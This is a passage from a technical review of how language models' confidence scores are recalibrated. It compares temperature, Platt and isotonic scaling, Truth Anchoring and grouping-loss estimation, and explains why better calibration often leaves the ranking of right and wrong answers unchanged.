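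Another of their experiments helps distinguish damage to the scale from damage to the signal. They took three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The first had only supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the second was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the third added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The raw ECE was 0.149 for the first and about 0.25 for the other two. After DACA, all three were between 0.046 and 0.060, and their Brier scores fell from 0.237, 0.282 and 0.282 to 0.213, 0.212 and 0.212. If preference training had destroyed information about correctness, the second and third versions should still have had worse Brier scores than the first after recalibration, so it seems to have mainly distorted the scale.

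Luo and colleagues also claim a benefit for selective prediction. At every confidence threshold from 0.55 to 0.95, the answers that passed were more accurate with DACA than without it. But DACA lowers an overconfident model's scores, so fewer answers pass the same threshold. Raising the threshold on the raw scores could also have produced a smaller, more accurate set. A fair comparison would hold the share of answers that pass fixed. None of the four measures in their main tables isolates how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

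In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) did measure the ranking, on larger and partly newer models. They asked models whether one variable directly causes another, saved the logits for "yes" and "no", and rescaled them at a range of temperatures without running the models again. For Gemma-4-31B, ECE and Brier score fell as the temperature rose. Qwen2.5-72B started with a lower ECE and changed less. AUROC barely changed for either model, as expected from the proofs when there are only two options.

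Raw confidence computed from the logits was a weak signal in this task, with a mean AUROC of 0.58 across the five models with 31 to 72 billion parameters. Confidence was often near 1.0 for both right and wrong answers. Raising the temperature lowered these values but gave users little help in deciding which causal claims to believe.

### Eleven small models and their stated confidence

Shen ran the most direct test of recalibration on a weak signal, using eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen prompted the models for the letter of an answer and a whole number for confidence. For each of the 22 pairs of model and task, Shen fitted temperature scaling,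 Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 200 questions and tested them on the rest, 1,271 for ARC-Challenge and 617 for TruthfulQA.

Before running the models, Shen found that the version of TruthfulQA in use listed the correct option first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first letter would have scored 100%. Shuffling the options cut that score to 24.8%. Without the shuffle, a habit of choosing the first letter would have inflated the models' measured accuracy, and the calibrators would have been fitted to those false figures.

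These eight pairs cover the range of results:

| Model and task | Accuracy | AUROC of raw score | Raw ECE | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ARC | 33.7% | 0.522 | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.519 | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.509 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
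| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.640 | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 87.9% | 0.579 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.629 | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.101 |

Platt scaling cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-0.5B on ARC from 0.497 to 0.022, but the model's stated confidence hardly separates its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.522). A paper that reported only calibration would miss this problem. With such a weak signal, a calibration map can be accurate only by giving nearly every answer about the same probability, close to the overall accuracy of 34%. Users can learn from the recalibrated confidence that the model is usually wrong, but not which of its answers are right.

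Averaged over all 22 pairs in the study, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.34 to about 0.06 but left the AUROC at 0.54. Individual AUROCs ranged from 0.468 to 0.655, and five were below 0.5. High accuracy didn't guarantee a useful signal. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC there was 0.509, so its confidence barely helped identify its errors. Its AUROC was higher on TruthfulQA, at 0.640, although it was much less accurate there.

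Larger models had better raw calibration because their accuracy rose towards a nearly constant level of stated confidence, not because they expressed more doubt where it was due. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every pair, whatever the size of the model.

Temperature scaling was also limited by the theoretical floor described earlier, which applies when confidence stays above one half and accuracy is below it. In eight pairs, the search for the best temperature ended at its upper limit of 100. Shen writes that the remaining ECE in these eight was within one percentage point of the floor. The paper's figures support this for five of them, while the other three were between 1.5 and 3 points above it. The search limit may explain part of the excess, since even a temperature of 100 lowers a stated confidence of 0.99 only to slightly above 0.51. Platt scaling, which includes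 an offset, brought seven of the eight pairs well below the floor. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, where the ECE was 0.116.

The paper's summary is also too favourable to Platt scaling in reporting that it and isotonic regression improved every pair and always beat temperature scaling. Temperature scaling had the lower ECE in six pairs, mostly by small margins, and all three methods made calibration slightly worse for Qwen2.5-14B on ARC. That model started with an ECE of 0.023, and an accuracy of 92% measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. With so little to correct, noise in the fit can outweigh the benefit.

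Each map also had to fit one particular model. In the 14 pairs where temperature scaling was feasible, mean ECE was 0.157 with a single shared temperature, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one for each combination of model and task. The right temperature for a single model could also vary widely between tasks. Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

### Certificates for answering without review

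An operator can't tell from a low ECE how many answers a model can safely give on its own. Shen's procedure looks for a confidence threshold with a guaranteed error rate, and if it finds none, the model must defer every question to a person. Each distinct stated confidence in the 200 calibration questions is a candidate threshold. For each candidate, the procedure computes the Clopper–Pearson limit at 95% confidence, adjusted for the number of candidates. It then chooses the lowest threshold whose limit is within the risk budget, because that one releases the most answers.

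The allowance makes the test strict. With 20 candidate thresholds, one that released all 200 answers could pass a 20% budget with at most about 24 errors (12%), and a 10% budget with at most about 8 (4%).

Three of the 22 pairs passed the 20% budget:

| Model and task | Share of questions answered | Error rate on answered questions | Error rate on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
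| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

The two ARC results provide little evidence about the confidence signal. Both models had error rates well under 20% on the whole test set, so a constant score would have allowed the operator to release every answer. Qwen2.5-14B deferred almost nothing, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 1.3 percentage points by deferring about one question in fifteen. Chance may also have affected which models received a certificate. Gemma3-12B did not receive one, although it was slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the ARC test questions. A model with Gemma3-12B's accuracy would average about 22 errors in 200 questions, which is close enough to the limit that it could fail on a slightly unlucky sample.

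On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B got 21.5% of all questions wrong, which is over the budget, but its stated confidence could be used to select a subset with 14.2% errors. For example, the model answered a question about domestic violence law wrongly with a stated confidence of 0.90. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.696, below the threshold of 0.702, so the model deferred the question. An AUROC of 0.629 can therefore be useful, but many correct answers are deferred too. Of the 617 test questions, the model would answer about 269 and pass about 348 to a person, even though roughly 250 of the deferred answers were right.

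This one success may depend on the wording of the prompt. Shen reran three models, including Qwen2.5-14B, on TruthfulQA with a reworded prompt and reports AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58, clearly below the 0.629 on which the certificate was based. Yet accuracy changed by no more than four points, and recalibration again reduced the ECE to 0.09 or less.

No pair met the 10% error budget. Qwen2.5-14B on ARC failed because it had too few labels. Its true error rate seems to be near 8%, but proving it is below 10% under the same allowance would take roughly 2,000 labelled questions instead of 200. More labels wouldn't help most of the other pairs, because their error rates were far above the budget and their scores couldn't isolate a group of answers with a lower error rate.

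Shen then applied thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20% error budget to TruthfulQA. All five models in this test exceeded the budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a temperature for each task helped only where the signal carried some information. For Gemma3-12B, which has an AUROC of 0.640 on TruthfulQA, the raw threshold let through 99.4% of answers, with an error rate 12.6 points over budget. After rescaling, it let through 34.8%, and the error rate was 0.9 points over. For Llama3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.519, the error rate was about 30 points over budget both before and after rescaling. About half of its released answers were wrong, the same proportion as for all its answers. For Gemma3-4B, no rescaled confidence reached the threshold, so the model answered nothing.

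### Which calibrator to use

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling achieved similar ECE in Shen's experiments, but Platt scaling kept all of the models' distinct confidence levels, 20.2 on average, while isotonic regression merged them into 5.3. In the worst cases isotonic regression left a single level, so an operator could only release every answer or none. Such merging may describe the labelled data fairly when a score has little relation to correctness, but some merged levels may have differed in accuracy by too little for a sample of 200 answers to reveal. Shen therefore used Platt scaling for all the certificates.

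The choice of calibrator matters less when both options are smooth maps that preserve the order of the scores. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) compares temperature scaling with beta calibration, a relative of Platt scaling designed for scores between 0 and 1. Each had the lower ECE in four of eight cases, by negligible margins, and both had identical results on a measure of ranking quality.

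CalArena, the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, makes a much wider comparison on tabular and image data. Its main metric is a calibrator's winrate, the share of other methods it beats on Brier score, averaged over experiments. Leaving the scores unchanged counts as one of the methods.

Recalibration helped some classifiers more than others. Among older models for two-class tabular data, leaving the scores unchanged won about half of its comparisons, and the best calibrators won only about 60%. Among two-class image classifiers, leaving the scores unchanged won fewer than 20%, and Platt scaling on the log-odds won more than 80%. The best two-class methods across both kinds of data were Platt scaling on the log-odds, beta calibration and a version of Platt scaling with a quadratic term. On the older tabular models, Platt scaling applied directly to probabilities did worse than no recalibration.

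Extra flexibility helped only with suitable constraints. Matrix scaling, which fits K(K + 1) parameters for K classes, barely improved on temperature scaling, which fits one. A version of matrix scaling with penalties that depend on the number of classes and labelled examples ranked first. General-purpose learning algorithms mostly performed worse than simple calibrators, but one of them, a small ensemble of decision trees, improved when Berta and colleagues forced it to preserve the order of the raw scores. This constraint helps prevent a calibrator from fitting noise, though it also means the calibrator can't repair a bad ranking.

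Berta and colleagues leave language models for future work, so the methods may rank differently there. The warning about overfitting probably still applies, because a project with a few hundred labelled answers has little data for fitting a flexible calibration map.

### Replacing the score instead of the map

If better calibration maps don't change how answers are ranked, an obvious comparison is to keep the task fixed and change the confidence score. Rabanser and Papernot did this with Gemma 3 4B on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. They compared the raw top probability of the first answer token, the same probability after temperature scaling, and the output of an ensemble of five copies of the model. Each copy was fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

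The measure was the accuracy gap between the real selective classifier and the ideal one, averaged over all levels of coverage. With the raw probability, the gap was 0.114 on ARC and 0.107 on MMLU. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE but did not change the gap, while the ensemble lowered both. Because these questions have more than two options, temperature scaling could in principle have changed how the answers ranked by confidence, so the unchanged gap is an empirical result rather than a consequence of the theorems on increasing maps.

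The ensemble's advantage has two possible sources. Rabanser and Papernot favour the explanation that disagreement among the copies supplies information that a single probability doesn't contain. But the copies had also received extra training, while the other two scores came from the original model. Testing a single fine-tuned copy would have shown how much of the gain came from training alone. Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in image recognition, with an ensemble of five independently trained networks. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, while the ensemble narrowed it most.

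The gap also depends heavily on the questions. For the raw probability, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the noisiest. A score that looks adequate on a benchmark of mostly easy questions may therefore fail on the questions where an operator most needs it.

### Limits of the design

A strictly increasing calibration map can't change AUROC, so the unchanged values in Shen's study were mathematically guaranteed. The experiments do show how large the scaling and ranking problems are. In most small models, the confidence scores were badly scaled, and a few hundred labels corrected much of that error, but the ranking was so poor that the corrected scores still couldn't be used to isolate a safe set of answers.

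It is uncertain how far this applies to stronger models. Shen's largest model has 14 billion parameters, and Kumar and colleagues examined temperature and AUROC together on only two models, with 31 and 72 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues included GPT-4o, but their evidence for it concerns calibration. Shen's AUROCs were highest among the larger models, so bigger models may well state their confidence more usefully, but Gemma3-12B's result on ARC is a reason not to assume so.

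Nearly all the questions had a short list of fixed options, which makes marking easy but lets a model score about 25% by guessing. In open-ended writing, a model can give the right answer in many forms or be partly right. Luo and colleagues tried to get around this by having the model judge its own free-form answer with "yes" or "no" and using the probability of "yes" as its confidence. With this score, DACA reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B on TruthfulQA from 0.310 to 0.052. DACA therefore improved calibration on free-form answers too, but the experiment did not test whether correct answers received higher confidence than wrong ones.

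Most of these studies also recalibrated just one signal. Shen used only stated confidence because it is available through any text interface, and deliberately left out token probabilities. An AUROC near 0.5 shows that the stated number is uninformative, but the model's probabilities, repeated samples or internal activations could still contain much more information. Shen's maps also couldn't reorder answers or use information besides the score, so the experiments can't rule out that a calibrator able to do either would improve the ranking.

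## Cases in which recalibration improved the ranking

Some researchers report that recalibration raised AUROC, in one experiment from 0.18 to 0.82. These results are consistent with the proofs that AUROC stays the same under a strictly increasing map of a single score. In some of the experiments, the map wasn't increasing. In others, the researchers changed a temperature before computing the score, which produced a new score rather than a function of the old one.

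### Informative scores in the wrong order

Suppose a model gives 300 answers, and a confidence score divides them into low, middle and high groups of 100, with accuracies of 90%, 10% and 90%. The 190 correct and 110 incorrect answers form 20,900 correct-incorrect pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 9,100 pairs and ties in another 2,700, so the AUROC is exactly 0.50.

The score identifies a group of answers that are nearly all wrong, even though it looks useless by that measure. Mapping each score to the accuracy of its group gives the low and high groups 0.9 and the middle group 0.1. The correct answer now has the higher score in 16,200 pairs and ties in 4,500, so the AUROC is 0.88. No function of this score can give a higher AUROC, because this one ranks the groups by accuracy.

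A company that tolerates a 10% error rate can release only the 100 answers in the high group if it thresholds the raw score, but 200 if it uses the mapped score.

Isotonic regression can't make full use of this information because it never reverses the order of two scores. It merges the low and middle groups at 0.5 and leaves the high group at 0.9. This raises the AUROC to 0.69, but only because many pairs that were in the wrong order now count as ties. The company can still release only 100 answers, so a higher AUROC doesn't always give an operator better choices.

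A simpler case is an inverted score, which is higher for answers that are more often wrong. Reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. Platt scaling can do this if the fitted slope is negative.

### Truth Anchoring

Srey and colleagues tested flexible maps on real scores. Their method, Truth Anchoring, is the small neural network described earlier that turns a raw score into a probability of being correct. It has three hidden layers of 32 units, and its output need not rise with the score. The training loss is the usual log-loss plus a penalty for ranking incorrect answers above correct ones, and early stopping is based on validation AUROC.

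The experiments tested the method on ten scores from five open models with three to nine billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and PopQA (facts about obscure people and things). Two of the scores, CoE-C and CoE-R, track how a model's internal state changes from one layer to the next. The table gives seven of the 150 results. Its last column shows the AUROC after reversing the raw score, which is one minus the raw AUROC.

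| Model and questions | Score | Raw AUROC | After Truth Anchoring | Raw score reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | Sequence probability | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | Stated confidence | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.052 |
| Gemma-2-9B, PopQA | CoE-C | 0.175 | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SciQ | CoE-R | 0.349 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | Semantic entropy | 0.493 | 0.746 | 0.507 |
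| Gemma-2-9B, PopQA | Stated confidence | 0.478 | 0.690 | 0.522 |
| Qwen-3-4B, PopQA | Semantic entropy | 0.368 | 0.422 | 0.632 |

The sequence probability of Ministral-3-8B and the stated confidence of Llama-3.2-3B already ranked answers well, and the network left their AUROCs unchanged. For Gemma-2-9B on PopQA, CoE-C usually ranked incorrect answers above correct ones. The network raised its AUROC from 0.175 to 0.822, the largest increase in the study, but reversing the sign of the score would have raised it slightly more.

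Semantic entropy for Llama-3.1-8B is closer to the three-group example. Its raw AUROC was at chance, so reversing the score would not have helped, but recalibration using only that score raised the AUROC to 0.746. Accuracy must therefore have risen with the score over part of its range and fallen over another part. The network did not always find the best order. On PopQA, semantic entropy for Qwen-3-4B stayed below chance after recalibration, although reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.632.

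Most of the large gains were in scores that ranked answers poorly before recalibration. Of the 64 results with a raw AUROC of at least 0.70, only two improved by more than 0.03. The 32 with a raw AUROC below 0.50 improved by 0.20 on average. This pattern isn't visible in the published averages. For Ministral-3-8B on TriviaQA, the average gain was 0.03, but six of the ten scores didn't change, and CoE-R and semantic entropy account for the whole gain. Srey and colleagues report that the average gains for this model are statistically significant. Their test compares five training runs of the network, so it shows that the result doesn't depend on the random seed. It doesn't show that the result would recur with other scores or questions.

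Calibration improved in 142 of the 150 cases. The worst exception was the stated confidence of Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, where ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.30. This score had the best ranking in the study, and the stopping rule may be the cause. When a score's ranking is already good, its validation AUROC has little room to improve, so training may end before the probabilities have settled.

Recalibration can improve confidence scores and still leave a wrong answer ranked above a right one. In one example, a model correctly named Lord Alan Sugar as the businessman who became Baron of Clapton, and Truth Anchoring raised the answer's entropy-based confidence from 0.17 to 0.27. In another, a model named Charles Dickens instead of Anthony Trollope as the novelist who worked for the Post Office, and Truth Anchoring lowered the answer's confidence from 0.88 to 0.59. The wrong answer still had more than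 twice the confidence of the right one.

### What a flexible map needs from its labels

Labels tell the network which way the score runs, and a small sample can mislead it. Srey and colleagues varied the number of labels for Ministral-3-8B and averaged the change in AUROC over the ten scores:

| Labelled answers | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.51 |
| 32 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
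| 128 | −0.01 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| All available | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

The fall of 0.51 on PopQA is close to the 0.54 that reversing all ten scores would cause. A strictly increasing map can't cause such a fall, however few labels there are. The scale was easier to learn than the order, and on TriviaQA eight labels reduced the average ECE by 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the full set.

The experiments with corrupted labels separate scale from order even more clearly. With half of the TriviaQA labels corrupted, the average ECE fell by 0.23, more than with clean labels. If corrupting a label means flipping it, those labels contained no information about which answers were right. The ECE could still fall because moving all scores towards the middle of the range makes an overconfident model look better calibrated. On SciQ, the average AUROC fell by 0.15 with half of the labels corrupted, but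 still rose by 0.04 with 30% corrupted.

Srey and colleagues also fitted maps on one question set and used them on another. ECE fell by 0.14 on average over the six pairings, while AUROC hardly changed. (They report an average AUROC gain of 0.24 percentage points, but this is the sum of the six changes, and the average is 0.04.) Maps fitted on SciQ and used on PopQA did worst, lowering AUROC by 0.06. Srey and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to PopQA's rare subjects, but their main results suggest a more specific cause. The raw AUROC of CoE-R was 0.349 on SciQ and 0.724 on PopQA, so a map that corrects the order on SciQ will reverse a good order on PopQA.

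Finally, giving the network two scores at once noticeably improved AUROC, especially when the two scores drew on different evidence, as CoE-C and stated confidence do.

### Temperature scaling with three or more options

Temperature scaling can change which of two questions has the higher confidence when the questions have three or more options, because the top option's probability depends on its lead over each of the others.

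If the gaps between the leading logit and the others are g₁, g₂ and so on, the top probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−g₁/T) + exp(−g₂/T) + …).

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three options, in which the logits are (−2, −3, −3) for one question and (0, −0.1, −3) for another.

| | Gaps to the other two options | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
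| Second question | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At T = 1, the first question has the higher confidence because its leading option has no close rival, but the order reverses at a temperature of about 1.7, and at T = 3 the second question has the higher confidence. At a low temperature, the order depends mainly on the gap to the runner-up, which contributes the largest term to the sum. At a high temperature, each term is close to 1 − g/T, where g is the gap, so the order depends on the total of the gaps, which is 2 for the first question and 3.1 for the second. With only two options, there is a single gap, so no temperature can change the order.

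Rabanser and Papernot expect few such swaps because two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. They underestimate the effect, since a pair can remain in its new order after its curves cross. Fitting a temperature of 3 therefore swaps every pair whose curves cross once between 1 and 3. The number of such pairs depends on the logits. The new order is not guaranteed to be better, because the usual fit minimises log-loss rather than ranking errors.

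Rabanser and Papernot describe mixed results from earlier work on classifiers. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration can make a model worse at choosing when to abstain. In 2023, Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, and Cattelan and Silva also reported small gains. The same procedure can improve or worsen the ranking of a pair of questions, which helps explain the disagreement. More flexible calibrators that transform each class separately can also reorder questions, but Le-Coz and colleagues found in 2024 that they consistently lowered AUROC.

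For language models, the effect seems small on multiple-choice questions, since temperature scaling didn't change the selective-classification gap in the Gemma 3 4B tests described earlier.

### Changing the temperature before sampling

When confidence comes from agreement among samples, the temperature also determines which answers the model produces. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, studied this case. Their procedure has four steps:

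1. Divide the logits at every token by T, and sample ten answers to the question.
2. Use a smaller language model to judge which answers have the same meaning, and group them accordingly.
3. Compute a confidence for each group. The simplest choice is the group's share of the ten samples.
4. Take the model's final answer from the group with the highest confidence.

Semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups. Earlier work fixed T at 0.5 or 1.0, but Lamb and colleagues fitted it for each model and question set.

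An invented example shows why T matters for ranking. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each of two questions. At T = 1, it gives its preferred answer 99% of the time on the first question and 90% on the second. At T = 0.5, these shares rise to 99.99% and 98.8%, so there is an 88% chance that all ten samples agree on both questions and both get a confidence of 1. At T = 2, the shares fall to 91% and 75%, and the chance of full agreement on both questions is only about 2%. Ten samples are therefore more likely to reveal the difference between the questions at the higher temperature. With more than two possible answers, raising the temperature can also change the order of the questions, as in the softmax example.

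Once both questions have a confidence of 1, no map can recover this difference.

Lamb and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions (questions typed into a search engine) and SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer. They fitted T on about 60,000 questions, using either a loss that falls as the tokens of the reference answers become more probable or a variant of that loss. They used the Brier score on 2,000 other questions to choose among settings, then tested on another 2,000.

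They also tried two more flexible methods. Adaptive temperature scaling trains an extra transformer layer to set a different temperature at each token. Their version of Platt scaling fits a separate weight and offset for every token in the vocabulary. The results below are for Qwen, and a group's confidence is its share of the samples. Each cell gives the calibration error of that confidence, followed by the AUROC of the semantic entropy. The calibration error is a version of ECE whose bins contain equal numbers of answers.

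| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, labelled T = 1.0 | 0.308 / 0.766 | 0.487 / 0.693 | 0.051 / 0.569 |
| Fixed, labelled T = 0.5 | 0.165 / 0.834 | 0.319 / 0.749 | 0.050 / 0.666 |
| One fitted temperature | 0.080 / 0.853 | 0.155 / 0.769 | 0.058 / 0.780 |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | 0.204 / 0.843 | 0.315 / 0.759 | 0.056 / 0.579 |
| Platt scaling | 0.170 / 0.839 | 0.314 / 0.746 | 0.050 / 0.665 |

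The fitted temperatures for these three columns were 1.80, 2.41 and 1.75. Fitting a single temperature gave the best AUROC on all three question sets. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, it also reduced calibration error to roughly half that of the better of the two fixed temperatures. On SQuAD, where Qwen gets about 94% of answers right, calibration became slightly worse, but AUROC improved by more than 0.11.

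The labels of the two fixed temperature settings, 0.5 and 1.0, may be swapped. A lower temperature makes samples agree more, so an overconfident model should be worst calibrated at 0.5, but the paper reports the worst calibration at 1.0. For Ministral on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature was 1.00 for several confidence measures, but most of those results nearly match the ones labelled 0.5. If the labels are swapped, the unmodified Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA, and fitting the temperature raised it by only 0.02, not 0.09.

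Some of the gain could also come from changes in the answers, because changing T can change which group ranks first and therefore which questions the model gets right. Lamb and colleagues avoided this problem in a second evaluation, which judged the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. That answer is the same at every temperature. Compared with the better fixed setting, the fitted temperature raised AUROC from 0.833 to 0.849 on TriviaQA, from 0.749 to 0.758 on Natural Questions and from 0.653 to 0.707 on SQuAD. Nearly half of the improvement on SQuAD therefore remains when the answers are held fixed, but the gains on the other two sets are small.

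Not every combination improved. For Ministral on Natural Questions, the AUROC of a confidence measure that combines agreement and token probability fell from 0.754 at the better fixed setting to 0.732 at the fitted temperature.

Lamb and colleagues argue that a single temperature works better than the flexible methods because it can't adapt to individual tokens. Filler words and punctuation are far more common than the words that carry meaning, so adaptive temperature scaling can reduce its training loss by fitting the filler. In their experiments, it often reached a training loss near zero but performed worse on meanings. Their case against Platt scaling is weaker. Its results are almost identical to those of the setting labelled 0.5, which suggests that the fit hardly changed the model. They trained it with a tenth of the learning rate they used for the single temperature, so it may have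 needed more training.

These experiments also give some reason to doubt the gains from Truth Anchoring. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 and 0.83 on TriviaQA at the two fixed temperatures. In the experiments by Srey and colleagues, its raw AUROC on the same question set was between 0.41 and 0.55. The models and prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that Truth Anchoring was partly correcting a problem in how Srey and colleagues computed the raw score.

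### Telling a misordered score from a weak one

Only the single-score version of Truth Anchoring recovers information that was already in the score. It can help when the score's relationship to correctness is reversed or non-monotonic, but not when the two are unrelated. Temperature scaling over several options uses information in the logits that the top probability doesn't preserve, and applying a temperature before sampling produces new samples. Gains from those two methods are evidence that the model can supply a better signal, not that remapping a weak signal can repair it.

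An operator can check whether recalibration could improve a score's ranking by plotting accuracy against the raw score on labelled answers. If accuracy rises steadily with the score, no map will improve the ranking. If accuracy falls anywhere as the score rises, a map that isn't increasing can help. If accuracy is flat, the operator needs a different signal. The plot requires a fair number of labels, because accuracy estimated from 100 answers in one part of the range has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The labels should also come from the questions the system will face, because the same score can be related to accuracy in opposite directions on two question sets, as CoE-R was on SciQ and PopQA.

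## Audits of what a confidence score leaves out

A plot of accuracy against the raw score can show whether accuracy rises with the score, but it hides differences between answers with the same score because it averages over them. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every answer has a confidence of 0.8 and 80% of the answers are right, but all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, yet anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every error.

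Researchers test whether a confidence score leaves out useful information, such as the topic of the question, by checking whether that information helps predict which answers with the same score are right. If it does, a calibrator can use it.

### Estimating the grouping loss

The grouping loss is the average variance of Q, the true chance of being correct, among answers that share a score. Nobody can observe Q for a single answer, which is simply right or wrong. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, showed how to estimate part of the variance from ordinary labels:

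1. Sort the labelled cases into bins by score.
2. Divide each bin into regions by other features of the input. A decision tree, trained on half of the labelled cases, looks for regions that differ in accuracy. Perez-Lebel and colleagues gave it the network's internal representation from just before the output layer.
3. On the other half, measure the accuracy in each region and the variance of these accuracies around the accuracy of the whole bin.
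4. Subtract the variance that sampling noise would produce.
5. Subtract the variance that comes from the width of the bin, since a bin mixes slightly different scores.

Suppose a bin holds 60 held-out answers, of which 42 (70%) are right. The tree divides them into two regions of 30, with 24 right (80%) in one and 18 right (60%) in the other. Each region's accuracy differs from the bin's by 0.1, so the variance is 0.01. Two random halves of the bin would also differ a little, so the sampling correction subtracts about 0.0033. If the bin covers scores from 0.6 to 0.8 and accuracy rises evenly over that range, the bin's width accounts for another 0.0033. This leaves an estimate of about 0.003, a third of the uncorrected figure.

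The procedure yields a lower bound because of a standard identity for variances. If R is the region an answer falls into, then

grouping loss = E[Var(E[Q | S, R] | S)] + E[Var(Q | S, R)].

The first term is the variance between regions, which can be estimated from labels. The second is the variance within regions, which can't be estimated this way but is never negative. Better regions move variance from the second term to the first, which tightens the lower bound. An estimate of zero therefore means only that this tree detected no variance between regions with these features.

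In simulations with a known grouping loss, the corrected estimate came close to the true value when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was far too high. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest about 15 bins and about a dozen answers per region.

They developed the method on image classifiers. They tested 15 networks trained on ordinary photographs on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, and isotonic regression didn't remove it. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. Networks with similar accuracy had quite different grouping losses. On photographs like those in the training data, they estimated little or no grouping loss.

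The text experiment had the same pattern. Perez-Lebel and colleagues trained BART, a language model from 2019, to judge whether a question from Yahoo Answers belonged to a given topic. They found grouping loss on five topics that the model hadn't seen in training, both before and after recalibration, but no evidence of it on the five topics it had seen. BART only made yes-or-no judgments in this test, so the results don't show how much grouping loss to expect when a model writes its own answers.

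### Questions about people, companies and songs

In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the estimator to written answers. They turned facts from YAGO, a public knowledge base, into about 10,000 questions on people's birth years, 10,000 on company founders and 9,400 on song composers. They also took features such as nationality and gender from YAGO, and measured a subject's popularity by the number of Wikipedia links to it.

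Chen and colleagues tested two confidence scores on answers to the questions from four open models in the LLaMA and Mistral families. One was the model's stated confidence. The other was SelfCheckGPT, which samples more answers to the same question and uses a second model to check whether they contradict the first.

Chen and colleagues used SelfCheckGPT to score Mistral-7B's confidence in its answers about the birth years of 5,000 people. The overall calibration curve ran close to the diagonal. When they split the answers by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Calibration was also better for well-known people than for obscure ones.

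Their remedy, which they call reconfidencing, fits a separate calibration curve for each subgroup of questions. A decision tree divides the questions into eight groups using the model's final-layer representation of each question, and isotonic regression fits the curve for each group. They used half of the questions for fitting and half for testing. The table compares this method with a single isotonic curve for all answers. Some of the published Brier scores are above 1, which is possible only if the squared error counts both outcomes, "right" and "wrong". All figures here are therefore halved to match the definition used so far.

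| Model, score and questions | Raw Brier score | Brier, one curve | Brier, eight curves | Estimated grouping loss, one curve | Estimated grouping loss, eight curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, stated confidence, composers | 0.642 | 0.171 | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT, composers | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0.135 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
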